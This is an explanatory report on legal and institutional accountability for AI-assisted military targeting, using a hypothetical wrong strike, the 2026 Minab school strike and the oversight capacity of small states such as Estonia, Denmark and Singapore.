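The US military's criminal code contains no specific war crimes, so prosecutors must charge a soldier with an ordinary offence such as murder, which fits a targeting error badly. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026), a blog, suggests using Article 92 of the code instead, which covers neglect of duty and would not require proof that anyone meant to hit a school. The International Criminal Court is unlikely to try anyone for an American strike on Iran, because neither country is a member. It could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case.

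### Can commanders and states answer for it instead?

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is guilty if people under his control commit crimes, he knew or should have known about them, and he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is less useful for decisions made with AI because it requires a crime by a subordinate. An analyst who makes an honest mistake has not committed one, and a program cannot commit a crime. The commander still answers for his own orders, but a prosecutor must then prove the commander's own state of mind.

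A state is easier to hold legally responsible than an individual. It answers for its armed forces' violations whether or not any individual is guilty, and it owes full reparation, including compensation. It is still responsible if each person in the chain was only a little careless. But it may owe nothing if its forces took every feasible precaution and were reasonably mistaken, and few courts can force a state to pay. Kumar notes that the United States has made "ex gratia" payments after some past strikes, but without admitting wrongdoing or aiming to meet international standards for compensation.

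### A hypothetical wrong strike

An army bombs a warehouse that its database lists as a rocket store. Traders turned the building into a food market two years ago, and the strike kills 30 people.

The photograph on file was four years old. The company that supplied it had newer pictures showing market stalls there but had not sent them, although its contract required yearly updates. The targeting software gave the building a score of 94 without displaying the photograph's date. One of the developer's engineers had asked for a date warning, but her managers had postponed it. An army tester found that the software gave old and new photographs equal weight, and told the commander. The trainer had planned a day of practice on outdated files, but the commander needed analysts quickly and cut the course from ten days to two. The analyst checked the score against the photograph, which matched the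 file, and approved the target. The commander ordered the strike after the legal adviser read "confirmed by imagery" and did not ask how old the imagery was.

| | What they could have known | What they could have changed | Which sanction could reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Its newer pictures showed a market | It could have sent them on time | Damages or loss of the contract; a fraud charge if it lied about dates |
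| Developer | Users could not see how old the data was | It could have displayed the date or blocked old files | Contract penalties, if the contract covers this; lawsuits by families face strong legal defences |
| Tester | The software ignored the age of photographs | He could have refused to certify it | Probably none, because he reported the fault; discipline if he had hidden it |
| Trainer | Analysts had never practised on outdated files | She could have refused to certify them as ready | Reprimand or removal |
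| Analyst | The photograph might be old, if somebody had taught her to ask | She could have requested a new picture or rejected the target | Reprimand or removal; a charge of neglect if she skipped a check she had learned |
| Legal adviser | The summary gave no date for the imagery | He could have withheld his approval until he had one | Reprimand, professional discipline or a charge of neglect |
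| Commander | The tester's warning and the effect of his own cut to the course | He could have suspended the software, restored the course or sent a drone to look | Loss of command or a charge of neglect; a war-crimes charge if he recognised the risk and accepted it |

Several of these people could have prevented the strike on their own, but they aren't equally to blame. The commander knew the most and had the most choices, while the analyst knew little and had few. Yet the analyst's name will appear in the log next to the word "approved", and an investigator who starts there may not look much beyond the analyst.

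The commander is also hard to convict. A prosecutor would have to prove that when he ordered this strike, he had the tester's warning in mind and realised that the photograph might be old. If he had read the report months earlier and forgotten it, he was only negligent. A court that accepts recklessness as enough for guilt might still convict him if he had received the warning again that morning.

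The developer has a reasonable defence if the army never asked for software that checks the age of files. In that case, the army should have checked the age itself, and somebody should have told the analysts that the software did not.

### How poor training moves blame upwards

Suppose the analyst had taken the full ten-day course, practised on outdated files and passed a test. If she then approves the warehouse without looking for a date, most of the fault at her stage is hers. Her commander can show that he gave her the knowledge she needed, and if he also gave her enough time, she has little excuse.

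In the original case, the analyst had only two days of training and nobody had told her that the date mattered. She still had some duty to ask questions, but it is hard to blame her for missing a danger she had no reason to suspect. The blame falls on whoever put her in the post unprepared. That might be the trainer, unless the trainer had objected in writing and the commander overruled her. If the commander had asked for more instructors and the ministry had refused, the ministry would share the blame. Responsibility ultimately rests with whoever knew, or should have known, that analysts were unprepared and had the power to act.

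Sanctions get weaker as blame moves up to more senior people. A colonel can quickly reprimand an analyst. A minister who cut a training budget has probably committed no crime and may have left office before anyone connects the cut with a strike. Ignorance also gives people some legal protection, since those who have never learned how their software fails are unlikely to be legally reckless about it. An army that didn't teach its staff about software errors would have more accidents but fewer people guilty of crimes. Some courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but that requires proof that a person suspected the truth and avoided finding out.

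State responsibility is the best answer to this problem. Failing to train analysts doesn't excuse the state, and may be evidence that it did not take feasible precautions. Investigators should therefore ask for training records and test results as well as the log of the strike. Without those records and results, they can't tell whether an analyst ignored a check they knew about or had never heard of it.

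### What do investigators know about Minab?

The missile strike on the school in Minab, on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, resembles the hypothetical case. Admiral Cooper, whose Central Command carried out the attack, ordered an investigation in March, led by a general from outside the chain of command. The Pentagon has not published the result. The best account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), in which anonymous officials involved in the investigation describe an accumulation of small failures.

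The school was still on file as a Revolutionary Guard facility. At least one American analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but had recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The order to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day left less time for final checks. The Maven software cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials did not know why. Palantir, which makes Maven, told the newspaper that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. The company has an obvious interest in saying this, but two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that people who use such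 tools often understand them differently from what the contract says. Training is supposed to correct such misunderstandings.

Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. This suggests the check was technically possible before the strike. Whether anyone was negligent to go without it depends on whether they knew the files were unreliable.

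These accounts link AI to the strike more clearly than earlier reports did, but they don't establish how large its part was. They also don't describe a classic responsibility gap, because people could have foreseen everything in them. One analyst noticed the changes, other people chose the target, and the computer systems did not connect the analyst's observation to the target.

A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The mission also reported that the Americans had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, a detail missing from the officials' account. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts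 cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the US State Department rejected the findings, and a White House spokesperson accused the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades".

Nobody can put the United States on trial for a war crime, so a prosecutor would have to find a particular person who was aware of the risk. A criminal court would also use a higher standard than "reasonable grounds". The 2019 note proves that somebody in the American government knew the site had changed, but not that anyone who approved the strike knew.

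The American record suggests that prosecutions are unlikely. After a US aircraft repeatedly struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, military investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. They decided this was not a war crime because the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts". Kumar calls the disciplinary measures minimal. She works for Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned over Minab, but her criticism of such inquiries is fair. They establish facts and recommend action, and in earlier cases they did not examine whether anyone had committed a war crime.

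The public may wait a long time for the Pentagon's own findings. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited sources who said that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the elections. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing. A draft law in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon could delay that deadline by maintaining that it is still investigating.

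### Can the Pentagon tell whether AI contributed?

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent civilian harm and learn from it, with 133 actions grouped under 11 objectives. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in May that the department had not fully achieved any of the objectives by the September 2025 deadline.

Some of the problems began before the second Trump administration. Offices struggled to hire qualified staff, and the committee in charge took until December 2024 to decide who was responsible for each action. Still, seven of the objectives were mostly complete by February 2025. Officials then proposed abolishing or shrinking much of the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the committee had stopped meeting, staff had left, and the Army had stopped paying for instructors who taught people to challenge plans.

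The Army also stopped paying for a database that was due to open in October 2025. It would have stored reports of civilian harm in a standard form, which investigators need in order to tell whether the same kind of error keeps occurring. The Intercept (2026) reports that the top American commander in the Iran war said in May that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of certain strikes.

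The cuts also affected training and review. The Intercept reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had taught a basic course to 212 people before its work was cut back. Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

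Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* describes the Pentagon as violating federal law. The inspector general concluded more cautiously that the department "may not comply" with the civilian-harm policy that the law requires. The Joint Staff disputed several findings and said the department was still meeting its legal duties, but according to the inspector general it provided no new evidence. The Pentagon's policy chief did not accept that the department needed a plan to ensure it complied.

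In September 2026 several witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, that investigators also know too little about the AI itself. According to Military Times, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributed to a wrong strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that small changes in the input can produce very different outputs, and that it may be hard to reconstruct why a complex system recommended a target. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said the public has often learned about military AI from journalists and whistleblowers rather than from governments.

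Good logs would solve part of this problem, but in the warehouse case they could not show what the commander was thinking or that the warehouse had become a market. To find that out, investigators need witnesses, recent images and access to the site. Kumar notes that Iran's internet shutdown made independent research there difficult.

Klasing proposed that the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved in an incident. This would take little effort, but the answer would be only as reliable as the records behind it. Congress would also learn little from a "yes", because Maven is part of most American targeting. It would learn more if the Pentagon had to describe what the software contributed, what the reviewers checked and how it had trained them.

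Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each attack in which AI generated the target. Investigators would know whom to question first, and that person would have a strong reason to ask before the strike whether the photographs were out of date. But if the job goes to a junior officer who can't see the evidence or stop the attack, the Pentagon will have chosen someone in advance to take the blame for failures they had little control over.

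## What do smaller states need?

The American military employs thousands of lawyers, analysts and engineers, and still has trouble supervising its AI. A small state must do the same work with perhaps a few dozen suitable people, and it usually gets its AI tools from a foreign company or ally that built and tested them for somebody else.

### Who counts as small?

There is no agreed definition of a small state. The Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations that Singapore founded in 1992, is open to countries with fewer than about ten million people. A state's ability to supervise AI depends less on its population than on how many qualified people it can spare and whether it buys enough for suppliers to want to keep its business. Kenya has more than 50 million people, but it may have little more influence over an American software company than Estonia, which has 1.4 million.

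Small states also differ greatly in wealth. The rich ones mainly lack people. Singapore can pay engineers to build tools for its own pilots, and Denmark has agreed to invest more than €19 billion in defence and security between 2024 and 2033. A poorer state may receive its software as a gift, perhaps inside a donated patrol boat, and have no budget for testing it. It may also lack expertise, data, infrastructure and institutional resources. Participants in five regional consultations held in 2025 described uneven access to all four, as Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute.

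### Tools built for somebody else

In *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, Argüello (2026) predicts that most states will buy or license advanced military AI rather than develop it, and will depend on their suppliers. Argüello, who works at the NPSGlobal foundation in Argentina, warns that a state may think it is acquiring a capability when it is "importing dependency".

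A buyer may not notice that it has bought AI. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Goussac and Boulanin (2026) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that AI can arrive as part of a new weapon, in an upgrade to an old one, or as separate software. Estonia has been buying rocket launchers, howitzers and air-defence missiles that contain AI or can have it added later. It bought some of them jointly with Finland or Latvia. If the partner country's engineers examine the software, Estonian operators may have to ask them why it is behaving strangely.

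Test results from abroad can mislead. For example, a Pacific coastguard might use a new program that found 95% of vessels in trials among steel trawlers in the North Sea. If 70% of the local boats are small and made of fibreglass, and the program finds only 60% of those but 95% of the rest, it finds (0.7 × 60%) + (0.3 × 95%), or about 71% of local boats. The supplier reported the trial result truthfully, but the officer at the screen would trust the program far more than she should. She could learn this only from a local test or from more detailed results than the supplier gave her.

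### Sixteen people for three seats

Suppose an army wants an operator, a reviewer and a legal adviser to supervise a targeting tool at all hours. Each post needs cover for 168 hours a week. A person on a 40-hour week might cover 32 of those hours, after leave, sickness and routine duties. One post therefore takes 168 ÷ 32 = 5.25 people, and three take 15.75, or about 16. If nobody can do more than one of the jobs, the army needs six people for each post, or 18 in total.

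| Arrangement | Hours to fill each week | Usable hours per person | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seat, all hours | 168 | 32 | 5.25 |
| Three seats, all hours | 504 | 32 | About 16 |
| Three seats for each of two systems | 1,008 | 32 | About 32 |
| Three seats, 12 hours a day on weekdays | 180 | 32 | About 6 |
| Three seats, all hours, in a crisis | 504 | 60 | About 9 |

Sixteen people are 0.4% of a force of 4,000, but few of its members could do these jobs. If the force has eight lawyers, filling the legal seat takes more than half of them, and the force still needs lawyers for discipline and contracts. If 60 people have the right technical skills, filling the three seats takes about a quarter of them, and the same 60 probably run the army's networks.

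The army also has to replace people who leave. If each person stays for three years, it needs five or six new ones every year. If they take a year to qualify, five or six are always in training, and the total rises to 21 or 22. Five people can cover 160 of the 168 hours a week that a seat must be staffed, but if one resigns, the other four can cover only 128. The army must then cover the remaining 40 hours with overtime or leave the seat empty.

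A state can reduce the number of staff it needs. A lawyer can be on call at home if decisions about targets can wait half an hour. A border agency can switch off its risk-scoring software at night and go back to ordinary checks, which cuts the staff it needs to about six. An air-defence battery can do neither. In a crisis, people can work much longer hours for a few weeks, but they will be exhausted when their mistakes matter most.

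### Estonia

The Estonian Ministry of Defence admits in its first military AI strategy, *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Estonia* (2025), that expertise across its institutions is "currently low" and that it has only a few experts. It plans to update teaching at the military academy, set up master's and doctoral programmes in defence AI, and work more closely with universities and companies. It also intends to spend 30–50% of its annual defence research budget on AI. The implementation plan is secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of it concerns human oversight.

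Estonia gets many of its soldiers through conscription. In 2027 it plans to call up 4,100 people for twelve months, of whom 344 will go to Cyber Command and 14 to the Intelligence Centre, according to Estonian World's *Estonia to introduce a universal 12-month military service*. They will train for six months and then serve for six.

Conscripts don't have long to supervise anything. If each can fill a seat for only half the year, one seat needs twice as many conscripts as full-year staff, or 10.5 a year. The 14 conscripts at the Intelligence Centre could fill little more than one seat. Each would leave after about 830 hours in the job, compared with the 5,000 hours of practice that Hawley and Mares cite for a complex skill. Conscripts can sort images or test software, but the reviewer should probably be a professional.

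Reservists can't fill the gap in peacetime either. One who serves two weeks a year provides about 64 usable hours, so it would take 137 of them to keep one seat occupied around the clock all year. They are more useful in a crisis, or for skills that the army lacks. *Small State, Digital Giant* (Huismans, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a study commissioned by Microsoft, describes how the cyber unit of Estonia's volunteer Defence League draws on specialists from private companies. At a large exercise in 2026, a school physics teacher spent a week building drone protection for vehicles (ERR News, *Spring Storm 2026 draws on civilian tech, civil engineering expertise*, 2026). A reservist who develops image-recognition software in civilian life could spend two weeks looking for faults in the army's own.

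Estonia cut its intake of conscripts from about 4,000 to 1,200 so that the professional soldiers who normally teach them could spend more of 2026 on their own training. ERR News' *EDF in so-called gap year but active-duty personnel training still not underway* (2026) reports that this intensive training was slow to start. It centres on firearms, basic survival skills and countering drones. Those are reasonable priorities for a country that fears a Russian attack, but they won't teach analysts to question an AI program's output.

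Estonia is also trying to teach civilian researchers about the military. Specialists from Tallinn University of Technology attended the Defence Forces' basic logistics course before the university began a project on AI for military logistics, according to ERR News' *Estonia's Defense Forces launch AI project with TalTech to remove logistics bottlenecks*. The government has since promised nearly €15 million for two research projects on defence technology and AI, according to The Baltic Times' *Estonia to Support Defense Technology and AI Development with €15 Million* (2026). Research funding can produce people who understand AI, but the army then has to compete with private salaries to keep them.

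### Denmark

Denmark is richer than Estonia and just as digital, but as of early 2024 its armed forces had not got much further with AI. The army follows battles using software from a Danish company, Systematic, but the armed forces had not bought the add-on that uses AI to spot unusual activity. Officers at the Royal Danish Defence College practised staff work on a simulation program more than 20 years old, and an AI laboratory there was still only an idea.

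Denmark spent less than 0.5% of its defence budget on research, compared with 1.7% in other EU countries, and relied on allies and industry for much of its expertise. It had bought American F-35 fighters before setting any rules of its own for military AI. Critics asked how the air force could use the jets' software and still follow the government's ethical principles for AI, which did not deal with war.

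Denmark has since extended conscription to women and is lengthening service from four months to eleven. This gives its forces more people to choose from, but conscripts serving eleven months will leave about as soon as Estonian conscripts do.

### Singapore

Singapore has gone furthest in building a career around this kind of work. Since 2022, its armed forces have had a Digital and Intelligence Service alongside the army, navy and air force. On 6 November 2026, the service opened a training command that will train its people from their first course through to senior leadership, as CNA's *SAF's Digital and Intelligence Service launches new training command* reports.

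A school for intelligence analysts is due to open under this command in April 2027. It will teach them to process large amounts of information with AI models and automated tools, according to *国防数码防卫与情报军新设训练指挥部 教军人用AI提取情报*, an article in Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper. The command will also train reservists and other parts of the armed forces. Singapore had planned to open the command in 2023 but gave priority to its operational units, so even this rich state deployed its digital units before it had organised their training.

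Singapore also relies on conscripts, but it keeps some of them longer. MINDEF (2026), the country's defence ministry, says it has set up ten schemes that let people earn diplomas or university credits during national service, in subjects that include AI. One scheme for polytechnic students lasts three years and three months. The Straits Times' *Merging studies with NS takes servicemen to front line of Singapore's cyberdefence* describes a 20-year-old who qualified as a specialist about ten months after enlisting. Someone like him could spend up to 4,000 hours in a post before leaving, nearly five times as many as an Estonian conscript. The scheme teaches cyber defence, but a state could train people to review AI outputs in the same way.

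Singapore can't solve its shortage of young people with money. Its fertility rate fell to 0.87 children per woman in 2025. The armed forces expect to train about as many junior commanders as before from smaller groups of conscripts, and each commander will have more responsibility, according to The Straits Times' *No change in number of NSFs in leadership roles*. For example, an infantry company will have four types of drone to look after.

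Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, has said that a person must stay in the loop. Fang's *AI will change warfare but people remain core to SAF* quotes him as saying that relying too much on technology would be a "dereliction of duty" to an algorithm "that you do not understand". This standard is demanding because an officer must do more than click "approve" to meet it. Singapore has not published test results showing how many of its officers do.

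### Costa Rica and Kenya

Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, so it has no conscripts or military reservists to call on, and its overseers would be police officers, border guards and coastguards. The Latin American consultation that Afina attended reflected this by covering law enforcement, border security and organised crime as well as the military.

Costa Rica has relied on outside help before. After criminals paralysed several ministries with ransomware in 2022, the United States gave it $25 million for cyber defence, including a centre to monitor attacks. A donor can equip such a centre, but Costa Rica needs 5.25 people for every desk it wants to staff day and night, and it has to keep paying them long after the grant runs out.

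Kenya hosted the African consultations in both 2024 and 2025. In 2025, participants there and at the year's four other consultations worked through a fictional purchase of military AI and decided which assurances to demand from the supplier. The exercise is useful practice for a state that will mostly buy its tools, but it is less help to the person who later has to judge what those tools show on the screen.

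### Is there any advantage in being small?

In a small force, the people who build a tool, use it and give the orders may all know one another. Singapore's air force has tested a system that suggests helicopter routes and cuts planning from two hours to 20 minutes. An air force unit helped to develop it, and the developers used pilots' feedback to improve it between each of its first five flights, according to The Straits Times' *RSAF trials new tools at Exercise Wallaby*. A person still approves the plan. If the air force keeps working this way, a pilot who finds that the system does not account for power lines could have the fault corrected before the next flight.

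Good ideas can also spread quickly. Estonia's main system for following a battle began in 2014–15 as a project by conscripts and reservists who worked in IT, and units throughout the Defence Forces now use it.

Testing is also easier for a small state to organise. The test with 59 planted errors described earlier takes about 197 hours of review, or about 12 hours each for a crew of 16. The state would then have tested everyone in the country who does the job.

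Such closeness makes independent reviewers hard to find. In a targeting cell of 16 people, an analyst who rejects a proposal may be contradicting the officer who chose the software, trained her and writes her annual report. Nobody outside the cell may understand the tool well enough to settle the dispute. A small state could ask an ally to send an examiner once a year.

### What can a small buyer put in a contract?

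The contract is often a small state's best chance to get what its overseers need, because a buyer has little to bargain with after signing. Goussac and Boulanin explain that the contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for particular failures. They advise states to turn general principles into testable requirements, such as acceptable error rates and the documents a supplier must provide.

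| Contract term | How it helps the overseer | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates by region, season and type of target | She knows when to check more carefully | New tests, if the supplier has never run them |
| A local test before final payment | It reveals faults that foreign trials missed | Staff time and a set of cases with known answers |
| Notice of updates and the right to delay them | The army can retest the software first | Some weeks with an older and perhaps less secure version |
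| Logs that the buyer stores and can read | Investigators can reconstruct a decision | Storage, and arguments over trade secrets |
| Training for the buyer's own instructors | Teaching continues after the supplier leaves | A higher price at the start |
| The right to suspend the tool without penalty | A commander can act on bad test results | The supplier may charge for the risk |

A local test can be small. Suppose a supplier claims an error rate of 2%, and an analyst checks 200 outputs from her own country against evidence from another source. If the claim holds there, she should find about four mistakes. If she finds 16, the tool almost certainly performs worse in her country than claimed. At ten minutes per output, the check takes about 33 hours, or roughly one analyst's working week.

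Small states have difficulty getting suppliers to agree to their terms, because a company that sells to the Pentagon may not rewrite its standard contract for a customer with 20 licences. Small states can buy together, as Estonia has done with its neighbours, and insist on the same terms. They can also publish what they expect from suppliers, as Goussac and Boulanin recommend, so that companies can design for it from the start. But their case studies are Ukraine, the United States and Britain, which all have more bargaining power than a typical small buyer.

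Argüello suggests that states share model clauses, which would save each ministry from hiring specialist lawyers. She also wants buyers to ask which country's laws bind the supplier, whether it can change the software remotely, and whether somebody could oblige it to put another state's interests first. A contract gives little protection if the supplier's government orders it to stop the service during a war.

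If a buyer can get only three of these terms, it should probably choose the local test, notice of updates and the right to suspend. It can then find faults itself, even if the supplier discloses very little.

### Should the supplier teach the overseers?

The supplier often knows the tool best, and a small state may have nobody else to train its staff. But the supplier wants satisfied customers who renew their licences, so its instructors have little reason to spend a day on the tool's worst failures. Some of this training will also be useless if the state later changes supplier, and the state may keep a poor product because its staff don't know how to use another.

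Training from the supplier is better than no training. A sensible compromise is for the supplier to teach the first course, watch the buyer's instructors teach the second, and leave them to run the third alone. The buyer should also own the course materials and either set the final test or ask another state to do so, because a supplier that tests its own students is in effect assessing its own product.

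### What can states share?

Finland and Estonia agreed on 30 June 2026 to share knowledge, develop AI together and cooperate on training, according to the Finnish Defence Forces' *Finland and Estonia Launch Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2026). The third party to the letter of intent is NestAI, a company that develops military AI. The letter commits no money. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the two countries want systems that work with those of their allies and don't depend on a single vendor. To meet the second aim, they will have to avoid depending on NestAI.

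A shared test centre would let several states split the cost of specialists and equipment. Estonia has a national cyber range (a protected network for exercises) and is building a space there for government agencies and companies to test AI. Each state would still need to check a shared centre's results locally, as it must with a supplier's. States may also hesitate to hand over real target images, because these reveal what they are watching.

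Regional courses need fewer instructors but take people away from their posts. If 16 overseers each attend a two-week course, their unit loses 1,024 usable hours, enough to staff one seat around the clock for six weeks, so they would have to go in small groups. Posting an officer to an ally's headquarters for a year teaches her more, but a state with six qualified reviewers would lose one of them for that year.

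States could also share overseers. Three states that each staff three seats around the clock need about 48 people in total, or about 37 if they share a single reviewer's seat. But one reviewer may not keep up if all three states are attacked at once, and governments often withhold their best intelligence from one another. Legal advisers are even harder to share, because the states may have joined different treaties and given their forces different rules on when to fire.

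### When should a state say no?

A state can also decline a tool that it cannot supervise. Estonia and Finland came close to stating this as a rule in a 2018 paper for the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. They wrote that an operator needs to understand how a weapon performs and the surroundings in which it will operate, and that an operator who doesn't "must not permit the weapon to deliver force".

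The risk of refusing an AI system depends on the threat a state faces. A visa office that turns down a risk-scoring program can carry on as before. Estonia, however, expects that it may have to fight a much larger army, and its strategy includes faster targeting as a way to make up for its small size. If it waited until it had enough experts, it might lack tools that its enemy was already using. Argüello nevertheless argues that states should learn to evaluate and supervise military AI before they get help acquiring sensitive capabilities.

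A state can often use a tool for only some decisions. The Pacific coastguard could let its program suggest where to send a patrol plane, since a mistake would waste only fuel, but refuse to board or detain anyone on the basis of the program's output alone. It would then need far fewer trained reviewers, because the plane's crew would see each boat for themselves.

### What have states asked the UN for?

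The General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI as a whole in December 2024, separately from the treaty talks on autonomous weapons. A later resolution, 80/58, affirms that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system, from design and purchase to retirement. It also recognises the need to narrow the AI gap between richer and poorer countries, and links this to helping states build the skills and institutions they need. In June 2026 the UN held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva.

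According to Afina, states in the regional consultations wanted practical tools and guidance for applying the principles they had already endorsed. They also wanted regular contact with the companies that make military AI, through neutral, independent channels. Many preferred to hold discussions between states at the UN, where all of them have a seat, instead of at separate summits.

So far the UN and its partners have mostly delivered meetings, reports and exercises. Participants said their governments had made progress since 2024 on national strategies, legal reviews and procurement, though this was their own assessment. Large differences in capacity remained. In July 2026 Argüello was still calling for cooperation to move beyond dialogue. She proposed a basic package that any state could use, with a shared vocabulary, checklists for assessing suppliers, templates for reporting incidents,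 and emergency contacts.

Incident reports may be the most valuable part of that package for small states, because each state uses a tool too little to discover its rarer faults. Suppose a program makes a particular dangerous mistake once in every 10,000 outputs, and a small state reviews 2,000 outputs a year. It can expect to see the mistake about once in five years, and the reviewer who sees it will probably have left before it happens again. Ten such states that shared their reports could expect to see it twice a year. Each would have to admit some of its failures to the others. A supplier might also try to forbid sharing in the contract, so buyers should secure the right to report faults before they sign.
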